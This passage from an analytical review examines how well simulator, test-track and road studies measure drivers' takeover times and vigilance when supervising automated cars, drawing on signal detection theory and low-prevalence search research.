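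De Winter and colleagues think researchers keep running the experiment because a time budget of five to seven seconds is ideal for writing papers. With less time, some participants crash and leave unusable data. With more, response times become long and varied, which makes it harder to detect differences between conditions. If this is right, researchers have chosen the time budget partly because it produces results that are easier to analyze, which is a poor reason for a regulator to adopt it.

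### The objections and the replies

De Winter and colleagues list the objections that reviewers and colleagues raised and reply to each. Several concern realism, such as the objection that future cars may issue requests more often. They reply that drivers can't rely on requests unless the requests are perfect, and that a car with perfect requests might as well do all the driving. The second claim is too strong, because recognising that the lane markings have disappeared may be much easier than driving safely without them. De Winter and colleagues themselves accept that a car's maps could show roadworks or an exit, but the car could then give 20 seconds' notice or more, and there would be no reason to test seven seconds.

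The experiments record much more than take-over time. Gold and colleagues had already measured eye movements and the quality of the manoeuvre in 2013. The measures are not independent, since a driver who reacts late has less time left and will necessarily do worse. Quality still needs its own measure, because the group in Gold's study with less notice reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

De Winter and colleagues think that research on how fatigue leads to crashes may require naturalistic studies, which record people in their ordinary driving. Some researchers had argued that if too little is known about fatigue, the remedy is more take-over experiments. But in studies with 1.5 to 3 hours of driving, among the longest De Winter and colleagues found, participants became tired and could still take over quickly. They also learned what to expect and became faster during the session, which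 works against any effect of fatigue. A three-hour simulator session with repeated take-overs may therefore resemble a dull commute less than its length suggests.

Critics said that results from manual driving cannot simply be applied to automated driving, because results always depend on context. De Winter and colleagues answer that if results are so sensitive to context, researchers should use real automated cars instead of simulators. But a simulator with only relative validity could still confirm that holding a phone slows people down when they take back control of an automated car, even if the times it measures shouldn't be trusted. This leaves a possibility between findings carrying over easily, which would mean the old literature was enough, and not carrying over at all, which would make the simulator useless.

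De Winter and colleagues say that it would be unreasonable to blame individual researchers for running these experiments. They want future studies to justify the time they give drivers to take over, use scenarios from manufacturers' own tests and look more at "silent" failures, in which the car gives no warning. The old design is still in use. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), participants read a text on a side screen until a request gave them eight seconds to take over.

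### Five drives instead of one

In 2024, researchers at the Technical University of Munich ran two simulator studies, published in 2026, that tried to give participants some repeated exposure to the system. Across the two studies, 45 people each made five 25-minute city drives over 9 to 13 days. The simulated car had a hands-free Level 2 system. Its gaze warnings followed the five-second limit in UN Regulation No 171 and a Euro NCAP limit of ten seconds in total within 30 seconds. The researchers asked participants to imagine they were driving home after a busy day, and put a phone holder and a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach.

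The first 22 participants had a car that handled everything. For the other 23, the car reached five limits in each drive, such as heavy rain or a difficult left turn, and issued a takeover request four seconds before switching off each time. About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, the car failed without warning for everyone. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign and kept going towards a construction barrier about 50 metres beyond it. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

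| | No announced limits | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The Munich researchers considered the failure controllable for an attentive driver. Despite the gaze warnings, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed or came very close to crashing. Drivers who had experienced announced limits reacted significantly faster and trusted the car less. Only three drivers crashed, too few to compare crash rates between the groups.

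Trust changed only modestly. In the first group, it rose slightly during drives and fell slightly in the days between, and both changes shrank over time until the failure lowered trust. Drivers in both groups consistently spent around 20% of the time looking away from the road. But in the first group, single glances away seemed to become longer over the first four drives, although the researchers did not test this statistically. The car's warnings may have kept the total flat. If so, a regulator who looked only at total glance time would conclude that nothing had changed.

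In the fifth drive, the first group's glances became shorter again, before anything had gone wrong. The Munich researchers suspect that participants knew it was the last session and expected something unusual. Such expectations are hard to remove from an experiment, and people driving home on an ordinary day don't have them.

Every participant met the silent failure in the fifth drive and no group met it in the first, so the study cannot show whether the crashes and near-crashes resulted from growing familiarity, as the researchers suggest, or whether new users would have done just as badly. The comparison between the two groups is better, but the researchers recruited them separately, in spring and autumn, rather than assigning people at random.

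Five drives also amount to only about two hours, which a commuter with a 25-minute journey would reach in under three days. Before each drive, the experimenter reminded participants that they were responsible for monitoring the car, a reminder that owners don't get. The Munich experiment improves on a single session, but it is still much closer to that than to ten months of use.

### Danger on demand

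In month-long field trials outside the simulator, such as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, researchers can watch habits form, but they cannot make the car drive at a barrier once those habits have formed. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would approve Gold's experiment in a real car without extreme precautions, such as inflatable obstacles. They also ask why anyone would sell such a car to the public if the experiment is too dangerous for volunteers.

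In a simulator, researchers can show every participant an accident at the same distance and in the same lane, with a clear lane beside it. This makes differences between groups much easier to attribute to what the researchers changed. Researchers can also study driver states that would be reckless to allow on a road. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), participants sat in a seat reclined to 45 degrees and were allowed to sleep until a voice told them to take over within 30 seconds.

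Repeatable events also let researchers vary the hazard itself. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), each participant faced two kinds of hazard, a pedestrian and a crash scene, while doing nothing else, having a conversation or performing a memory task. The hazard mattered more than the task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and the crash scene to faster and steadier ones. Generalising from a single scenario is therefore risky. Zhang and colleagues mention a predictive model of take-over times based on six experiments, all of which used the same hazard, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. Brunswik's advice to sample situations as carefully as people applies here, and it is fairly easy to follow in a simulator.

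Researchers who use simulators often acknowledge the limits of the method. The Munich researchers write that a simulator cannot fully reproduce how complex and unpredictable city traffic is, and that their participants were mostly young men. Zhang and colleagues note that people may feel less at risk in a simulator and so have less reason to hurry, which would make the measured takeover times too long. De Winter and colleagues expect the times to be too short, because participants are fresh and know that something will happen. Both effects are plausible, and more simulator data cannot show which is larger. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

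## The same measures in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads

Giving people the same task in a simulator and in a real car is the most direct way to find out whether simulator take-over times are too long or too short. Few researchers have done this with automation. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton published one such comparison in 2017, and *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) describes it in detail.

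### A simulator and a Tesla

The simulator data came from the part of Eriksson and Stanton's routine take-over experiment in which participants only watched the system. For the road data, 12 people drove a Tesla Model S on two English motorways with its Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. An experimenter in the back seat triggered the prompts, which appeared on an iPad beside the instrument cluster and were spoken by a computer voice like the one in the simulator. In both settings, a prompt came every 30 to 45 seconds, alternately asking drivers to take over and telling them that automation was available. Eriksson told everyone to respond only when they felt it was safe.

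| | Simulator | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back control: median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Taking back control: fastest and slowest | 1.97 s, 25.75 s | 1.21 s, 15.41 s |
| Handing over to the car: median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Handing over to the car: fastest and slowest | 2.82 s, 23.88 s | 1.33 s, 25.16 s |

Drivers took back control about a second and a half sooner on the road, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. Eriksson thinks this is mainly because a real motorway feels riskier, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that people in simulators have less reason to hurry.

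But the two groups differed in more than setting. In the simulator, participants had to press a button on a touch screen in the centre console, while the Tesla drivers could push a stalk, brake or turn the wheel. The Tesla drivers had also used driver assistance before and had taken extra driver training, which the insurance required. Eriksson considers these differences minor because earlier studies of other in-car tasks found gaps of a similar size between simulator and road. That is only indirect evidence, and finding a button on a screen could easily account for much of the extra time.

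Eriksson also claims strong evidence of relative validity, based on a correlation. Eriksson paired each Tesla driver with a simulator driver of the same gender and similar age and experience, then pooled the times from each setting, sorted both lists from fastest to slowest and correlated them. The correlation was 0.97 for taking back control and 0.96 for handing it over.

Sorting the lists makes a high correlation almost inevitable. Here are some invented times for four people who drive in both settings:

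| Driver | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 6 s |
| B | 4 s | 3 s |
| C | 5 s | 2 s |
| D | 9 s | 2.5 s |

The fastest driver in the simulator is the slowest on the road, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.59. Sorting each column separately raises the correlation above 0.99.

A correlation of sorted times shows that the two distributions have a similar shape. In both settings, most of Eriksson's drivers were fairly quick and a few were very slow, so a designer who sees a long tail in the simulator should expect one on the road. But the correlation would be just as high if every simulator time were twice as long.

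Relative validity in Blaauw's sense depends on whether conditions fall in the same order in the simulator and on the road. Eriksson tested only two conditions in both settings, taking over and handing over. Taking over was slower than handing over in the simulator but very slightly faster on the road. The difference on the road is too small to prove much, but it doesn't support the claim of relative validity.

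Even identical times on the motorway would be weak evidence about emergencies, where the time depends much less on caution or impatience and much more on how fast drivers notice the hazard, understand it and move. Someone who feels no danger in a simulator may respond slowly to a routine request and still brake at once when a crashed car appears ahead. The gap of a second and a half could therefore shrink in an emergency, but it could also grow, because hard braking and swerving in a real car produce forces that most simulators reproduce poorly or not at all.

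Eriksson points out that the median of 3.08 seconds on the road is close to the average of 2.96 seconds in earlier studies, which mostly gave simulator drivers a deadline. But those studies differ from the Tesla drive in urgency and setting, and the effects of these two differences may have cancelled out. Eriksson also cites a figure from Google, whose professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 failures on public roads. They were paid to watch for failures, so they were probably much better prepared than an ordinary owner.

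In *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues*, Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019) had 20 people rate how willing they would be to resume control of an automated vehicle, and how safe they felt, in various situations on the road and in the automation simulator at Monash University in Australia. The ratings were similar, and the researchers concluded that the simulator was valid. This is good evidence for using it to study when people would want to take over, but not how fast or how well they would do it, because the study did not time any take-overs.

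### The hidden driver

Researchers who want to study automated driving on real roads have often had no suitable car to test. One solution is the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person drives in place of the automation. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) used a Volvo with a second steering wheel and set of pedals for a driver in the middle of the back seat, out of the participant's sight. Participants believed that the car was driving itself.

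Unlike a simulator, the car gives participants real motion and a real view of the road. But it drives only as well or as badly as the person controlling it from the back seat, and participants ride with staff who run the test and keep them safe. Pipkorn's participants all worked for Volvo, although none developed automated driving.

The experiments covered both assisted and automated driving.

| Driver's task | Event | Notice | Outcome |
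|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise for 30 minutes on a test track | The car ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary object | None | 21 of 76 drivers crashed |
| Play a game on a test track while the car drives | The car ahead moves aside and reveals a path marked by cones | Request 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone | None of 17 drivers crashed |
| Do as they like for 30 minutes on a test track while the car drives | The same as in the first experiment | Request 9 or 18 seconds before the object | No driver crashed |
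| Do as they like on public roads while the car drives | No hazard | Request without an emergency | All 30 drivers switched off the automation within 10 seconds |

In the first experiment, by Victor and colleagues, drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. Pipkorn went back to the videos and noted when each driver looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. All but one of the 76 looked surprised, so nearly everyone who crashed seems to have noticed that something was wrong. Some of them never put their hands on the wheel, and others did so too late. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout steered no earlier than the rest.

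Drivers' trust in the system was much more closely related to how they responded than the position of their hands was. Drivers who reported high trust generally responded later, and only drivers in this group crashed. In interviews after the drive, those who crashed said they had expected the car to avoid the object. Some may have arrived at this explanation only afterwards, but it fits the videos, in which drivers look surprised and then wait.

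### Cones on a test track

Drivers who have just switched off the automation may react later or steer and brake more harshly than if they had been driving all along. Researchers call these changes after-effects, and simulator studies had found large ones. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) looked for them in the experiment with the cones.

Participants followed another car round a rural test track at up to about 70 km/h. They steered through the cones twice while driving manually, once for practice and once as a baseline, then again after 4.5 minutes of automation and after 14 minutes. Half the group started with the longer automated period. The take-over request was a tone, a tug of the seat belt and a message. To switch off the automation, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. The cones came into view five to seven seconds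 after the request.

| | Manual | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean take-over time | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Time left before the first cone when drivers began to steer | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Mean peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

On the test track, drivers began to steer slightly earlier after automation than in manual driving, and steered a little more sharply. Their peak sideways acceleration was 15 to 23% higher, but still far below the roughly 4 m/s² that counts as an evasive manoeuvre. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, accelerations were two to three times as high after automation as in manual driving.

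The longer period of automation seemed to slow drivers by about 0.6 seconds, but much of this delay was due to the buttons. After 14 minutes of automation, four drivers released the buttons too early and had to try again. Excluding them, the mean take-over time was 3.12 seconds. Regular owners would probably learn to use the buttons within days. The longer take-over time here therefore mostly reflected forgetting the procedure, rather than reduced awareness of the road.

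The results may understate the after-effects. The manual baseline always came before the automated runs, so participants had driven through the cones at least twice by the time they first took over from the automation. That practice may have offset any harm. Also, with only 17 drivers, the absence of crashes is compatible with a true crash rate as high as 16%.

### The same hazard with a request

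Pipkorn then repeated the event that had caused the 21 crashes. This time some participants spent half an hour in a car that drove itself and then issued a request to take over, either 18 or 9 seconds before they would have reached the object. The car ahead moved aside about three seconds before they would have reached it, so drivers had 15 or 6 seconds to get ready. A third group drove with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves steering to the driver.

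Nobody in any group crashed. Drivers with the early request generally braked first, in some cases before they could see the object, and the cruise-control group responded slightly sooner than drivers with the late request. Pipkorn concludes that drivers understand from a clear request that they are now responsible for handling whatever happens, which they had not understood when using the nearly perfect assisted-driving system.

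The request can't be the whole explanation, because the cruise-control drivers avoided the object without one. Like the other two groups, they were steering when the object appeared. The drivers who crashed had been watching a car that had driven itself well for half an hour and gave no sign that it was about to stop doing so.

This experiment also contradicts one of the clearest findings from simulators. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers with a longer time budget took longer to take over. On the test track, drivers took about as long to switch off the automation with 18 seconds' notice as with 9. Pipkorn attributes this to how the experiments were set up, which is a more convincing explanation than a failure of relative validity. In a typical simulator experiment, the hazard is already visible when the request sounds and drivers can switch off the automation by braking or steering,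 so those with more time can wait until the situation looks urgent. On the track, the hazard was not yet visible, and drivers had to press the buttons before they could do anything else. A simulator with the same buttons and order of events might well have produced the same result.

### Requests in real traffic

In the last experiment, the hidden driver took 30 people onto public roads in Sweden for about an hour (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023, *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*). Each person received four requests to take over, each after five or six minutes of automated driving, during which they could read, use their phones or look out of the window. At 38% of the requests, drivers were already looking at the road. Those looking at something like a phone were generally slower at every step, and where drivers were looking mattered more than how many requests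 they had already had.

Everyone switched off the automation within 10 seconds. Pipkorn compares this with a UN regulation for low-speed automated driving, which requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after an unanswered request before beginning its own emergency stop. Still, this limit leaves little margin for the slowest drivers. Drivers in the track and road experiments took 2.9 to 4.1 seconds on average to switch off the automation, but one took 11.6 seconds on the test track.

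Switching off the automation did not mean that drivers were watching the road. After 72% of the requests, they first looked down at the instrument cluster, where the message was. It took 15 seconds from the request for their attention to the road to return to the level of manual driving. About 5% pressed the buttons without having glanced ahead at all. If take-over time ends at the button press, these drivers count as successes. (A message projected onto the windscreen might have drawn their eyes to the road instead, so the 15 seconds may be partly specific to this display.)

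Simulator and road studies agree to some extent on how slowly drivers' eyes return to the road, though the studies differed in many other ways. Pipkorn cites a 2014 simulator study in which some drivers received a request after looking away for at least 10 seconds. Five to ten seconds after the automation switched off, these drivers were looking at the road ahead only 58% of the time, and by 15 to 20 seconds this had risen to 80%.

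Pipkorn's participants had practised with the system. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) also used a hidden driver in real traffic, but according to Pipkorn they gave their participants in San Francisco no training. These drivers took over safely but needed significantly longer. Someone who has just bought or rented a car is more like them than like a participant who has practised.

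### The wider record of validation

Most comparisons of simulators with real driving concern manual driving. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and was not valid in a third. The measures included average speed, lane position and the number of errors. According to the review, simulator studies often describe the evidence for validity poorly.

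Several comparisons suggest that simulators exaggerate both driving errors and the benefits of driver aids. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, truck drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times on the road. An examiner who used the simulator could fail people who drive a real truck well. *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator* tested a display that helps drivers catch green lights. The display reduced speeding and fuel use in both settings, but by less on the road. The simulator had relative validity for some measures and absolute validity for none, so it could show that the display helped but not how much fuel it would save.

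How closely simulator behaviour matches behaviour on the road also depends on the type of situation. *Mind the Gap* compared 25 people in a simulator with drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. The match was good when drivers had to react to something, and their braking was realistic when another car cut in, but results varied in other scenarios. This is mildly encouraging for emergency take-overs, which are also reactions. However, the participants were driving manually, with their hands already on the wheel when the other car appeared.

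Himmels, Fischer and colleagues (2024) note in *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* that nearly everyone thinks simulators need validation, but there is little agreement on how to do it. They look to aviation and aerospace for existing standards. Researchers may also conclude that a simulator is valid because they found no significant difference between simulated and real driving, when their study was too small to detect one.

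Suppose that 20 people take over once in each setting, and that the difference between a person's two takeover times has a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If the average difference in the sample is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.7 seconds. If the simulator were off by half a second, the researchers would usually miss it. An equivalence test avoids this problem because researchers first decide how large a difference they can tolerate, then call the settings equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. In this invented example, a maker that could tolerate half a second would need more than 20 participants.

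### How much the setting explains

Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that simulators exaggerate after-effects, but they admit that the timing of the takeover request could explain the difference. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the request and the accident appeared together. Manual drivers could respond at once, while drivers coming out of automation first had to put down what they were doing and find the wheel and pedals. By the time they acted, they were closer to the accident and had to brake or swerve harder. On the test track, most drivers had completed these steps before the cones came into view.

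A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. A driver who brakes evenly and stops just short of an obstacle needs a deceleration of

v / (2t)

where v is the car's speed and t is how many seconds away the obstacle is, at that speed, when braking begins. At 120 km/h, this is 2.4 m/s² for a driver who starts seven seconds away and 4.2 m/s² for one who starts four seconds away. So a delay of three seconds makes the stop 75% harsher, even if the driver is fully alert and a real car would feel exactly like the simulator. At 70 km/h, the same two drivers would need only 1.4 and 2.4 m/s². The lost time therefore probably explains a good part of the harsh braking in Gold's simulator, and the lower speed helps to explain why everyone on the test track was so gentle.

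Research on longer automated drives supports the same conclusion. Pipkorn and colleagues found on a test track that 14 minutes of automation harmed driving hardly more than 4.5 minutes did. Two simulator studies that seem to conflict with this result compared longer periods, 10 minutes with an hour and 25 minutes with 50. A third simulator study, with durations similar to those on the track, found no harm to driving performance.

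Take-over times in simulators and on the test track agreed closely. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, based almost entirely on simulator data, predicts a mean of about 3.20 seconds for a time budget of 10 seconds, and Pipkorn and colleagues estimated 3.22 seconds on the track. This may be partly luck, because the drivers on the track had to hold down two buttons and had no hazard in view. Another set of simulator results, from McDonald and colleagues' review, gave a prediction of 3.75 seconds.

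To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would have to run the same experiment in a simulator and on a track, with the same car controls, the same request and the same hazard at the same moment. Pipkorn proposes this as the next step. The evidence so far suggests that the setting has some effect, but that differences in task and timing account for much of the apparent difference between simulators and roads.

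Experiments can also either overstate or understate the danger. Simulator studies made automated driving with a well-timed request to take over look more dangerous than it was on the test track. But experiments in which a request always comes can make supervision look safer than it is, because in assisted driving the car may give no warning. This second error comes from the task, so moving the same experiment to a real road would not correct it.

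Car makers therefore can't correct simulator takeover times with a single factor. In the Tesla comparison, the median time on the road was about two thirds of that in the simulator. If a maker had used that ratio to adjust the meta-analysis's prediction for the cones, it would have expected drivers to take over in about 2.2 seconds, one second less than they needed.

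## Studies of sustained attention and rare events

In the track and road experiments, drivers had something to respond to within about half an hour. The owner of an assisted-driving (Level 2) car may have to keep watching for months before the car misses a hazard. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and clearly motivated, but according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

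Mackworth asked participants to watch a clock-like dial and report when its hand, which normally moved in single steps, made an occasional double step. As they watched longer, they reported fewer double steps and responded more slowly. This decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a monitoring task is called the **vigilance decrement**. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback each improved performance, and amphetamines improved it for a short while.

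Lisanne Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, warned in 1983 that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something on which very little happens (quoted in Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016, *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*). If she is right, nobody can do for very long what a Level 2 car requires of its driver.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Someone who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them apart from everything else. Or they may see as well as before and want more evidence before they say anything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations by counting false alarms as well as hits:

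d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the hit rate (the share of signals the person reports) and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events they report as signals). The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. **Sensitivity**, d′, is higher when the person tells signals from harmless events more reliably. The **criterion**, c, is higher when the person needs more evidence before reporting a signal.

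Suppose that a driver's hit rate falls from 90% to 80% during a drive (invented numbers).

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 80% | 4.3% | 2.56 | 0.44 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

A stricter criterion and lower sensitivity produce the same fall in hits, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A driver with a stricter criterion might respond to a reminder of the consequences of a crash, while one with lower sensitivity probably needs a rest.

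In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, many of the drivers who crashed looked surprised and then waited for the car to deal with the object. That looks more like a strict criterion for intervening than poor sensitivity. But the experiment presented only one hazard per driver and didn't record needless interventions, so it lacks the false-alarm rate needed to distinguish the two.

### Monitoring a simulated car

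Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for road hazards. Detections fell steeply during the drive and responses slowed. Participants also found the task demanding and stressful.

In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen recount that the same group then varied how hard the monitoring was. Sixty students rode along a straight, foggy road past cars that had stopped at junctions. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and the students had to press a button when they saw one that did. Each car was visible for a third of a second, and a new one came every two or every four seconds.

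Participants detected fewer hazards when the cars came faster and when participants couldn't predict which side the next car would be on. Between the first and last ten minutes, detections fell by 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, but the experiment was too small to show that the decline depended on difficulty. Most of the fall came between the first and second ten minutes. Sensitivity dropped and the criterion became stricter. Some of the change in criterion may come from the practice drive, in which dangerous cars were about twice as common.

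Mishler and Chen used an easier task. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video of a drive in which an oncoming car passed every two seconds. Of the 1,350 cars, 68 crossed the centre line, and participants had five seconds to respond to each of these by pressing the space bar.

| | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Mean response time | 1.03 s | 1.11 s |
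| d′, from these averages | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| c, from these averages | −0.15 | 0.25 |

The hit rate remained high at 93.8%, but misses rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. In their own analysis, Mishler and Chen used different formulas for sensitivity and criterion but also found that sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter.

A later experiment by Greenlee and colleagues compared manual with automated driving. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) report in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* that people who drove manually did as well at the end as at the start. With the automation on, drivers became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and raised more false alarms.

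False alarms fell in one of these experiments, rose in another and hardly changed in the rest. But in all of them, people became worse at telling hazards from harmless events as the drive went on. A stricter criterion therefore can't fully explain the vigilance decrement in these simulated cars.

### Too much to do or too little

Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at watching for rare events over time. Some hold the overload view, that watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than people can restore it. A designer who agrees would give drivers less to do. Others hold the underload view, that watching is so dull that people's minds wander, which would lead a designer to give drivers more to do.

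Greenlee and colleagues favour the overload explanation because detection got worse when the task got harder. But a harder task would produce more misses from the first minute under either explanation. A steeper decline in detection over time would be better evidence for overload, though the result on that was inconclusive.

Mishler and Chen tested the two views by interrupting some participants with eight spoken yes-or-no questions spread over the 45 minutes. Participants who were asked trivial questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year, detected 98.0% of the hazards. Those who were asked about the road, including the speed limit, detected 94.5%, the same as those who were asked no questions.

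The trivial questions helped, which is evidence against a pure overload view. Mishler and Chen think the road questions didn't help because they competed with the monitoring for visual attention, and conclude that overload and underload both contribute. This explanation doesn't fit well with their procedure, in which no question coincided with a hazard. Eight short questions in 45 minutes also seem too few to exhaust anyone. The evidence is stronger that a few seconds of easy conversation every five minutes or so can prevent much of the decline, and many drivers get at least that from a passenger.

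### Hancock's critique

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, asks how far laboratories create the psychological processes that researchers discover in them. In the paper's subtitle, Hancock calls such phenomena "iatrogenic", the medical term for harm caused by treatment. Hancock prefers to interpret the vigilance decrement, a fall in detections, as a result of forcing people to monitor something they have no reason of their own to watch, rather than as the usual shrinking capacity to detect signals.

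The decrement also occurs outside the laboratory, where the problem began when trained radar observers missed submarines. This doesn't refute Hancock, however, because the radar watch was enforced monitoring too.

Some researchers had blamed the vigilance decrement on artificial displays, and detection stayed stable in one experiment with a moving, fairly realistic scene. Greenlee and colleagues answer that detection fell on their simulated road, which was also a moving scene. They suspect that the length of the task and the rate of events matter more than realism. But their simulation was only partly realistic, since drivers passed a stopped car every two seconds for 40 minutes and each car vanished after a third of a second.

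Cabrall and colleagues checked more systematically how far research on driving resembles the classic experiments. They used the most cited papers on vigilance to compile 18 features of situations in which the decrement appears, such as an isolated person, rare signals and a prolonged task. They then looked for these features in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance. Tasks in which both the signal and the response were part of normal driving had on average only 36% of the features, and another 46% were unspecified. Only 21% of these tasks had a reported signal rate.

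They also found that the simulator tasks differed from those on the road.

| Driving vigilance tasks | In simulators | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Participants had to hold a fixed speed or lane position | 74% | 36% |
| Participants drove "normally" or by similarly loose rules | 15% | 55% |
| Other traffic was present | 48% | 91% |

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that published experiments on driving vigilance have little overlap with the well-known vigilance decrement, and that it is still unclear what vigilance means on a real road. But most of those experiments involved manual driving. Supervising a Level 2 car is closer to Mackworth's clock task, because drivers watch for long periods and seldom need to act.

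For Level 2 cars, Hancock's argument seems to me half right. Regulation also requires owners to keep watch, so enforced monitoring exists outside experiments. But owners can relieve the boredom in ways that participants can't. Greenlee's students handed over their phones and watches before the drive and didn't know how long it would last. An owner can turn on the radio, talk, stop for coffee or drive manually for a while. An owner can also relieve the boredom by picking up a phone, but then stops watching. Field studies are needed to measure how often that happens over weeks of driving.

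### Where the attention goes

Jalal Eddine and colleagues had twenty-seven people drive a simulator for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with automation, passing ten billboards in each drive. Participants were more likely to look at the billboards they passed during automated driving, and more likely to recognise them in an unexpected memory test afterwards. This contradicts the idea that attention simply runs out when drivers have nothing to do, because they would then take in less of everything.

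The drive lasted only ten minutes, and the experiment didn't test whether attending to the billboards made drivers miss hazards. Still, it suggests that drivers who don't have to steer may have spare attention and direct some of it to things unrelated to supervising the car. A camera that checks only whether the driver's head and eyes point roughly forwards may not distinguish a driver watching traffic from one reading an advertisement.

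An older experiment that Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe is stronger evidence against using gaze as a measure of control. Drivers who talked on a phone were as likely to look at billboards as drivers who didn't, but they recognised fewer of them afterwards. An eye-tracker would have recorded no difference between the two groups.

### Rare targets

People miss things because they are rare, as well as because of time on task. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Each bag stays on the screen until the screener moves on, so the task resembles reviewing an agent's code more than it resembles driving, where hazards arrive whether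 or not anyone is looking.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true average is lower.

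In the simulated cars, people became worse at telling hazards from harmless events as the drive went on. Rare targets instead make people more ready to report that nothing is there, without reducing their ability to tell the difference.

A stricter criterion can even be reasonable. For a person who wants to make as few errors as possible, and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion under the usual assumptions of the theory is

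c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the share of events that are signals. With the sensitivity of 2.56 from the earlier example, this gives:

| Share of events that are signals | Best criterion | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 90% |
| 5% | 1.15 | 55% |
| 1% | 1.79 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 2.69 | 8% |

At one signal in a thousand, this person misses 92% of the signals without any loss of sensitivity, and makes fewer errors in total than a more watchful colleague. But failing to brake for a stationary lorry is much worse than braking for a shadow. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at one in a thousand returns to zero and the hit rate to 90%. So when hazards are rare, the hit rate depends heavily on what people think is at stake, and a simulator is a poor place to find that out about drivers.

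### Airport screeners

Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and they were still doing better in the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

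*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites on-the-job miss rates of up to 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists. These rates don't isolate the effect of rarity, because some of the targets may simply be hard to see.

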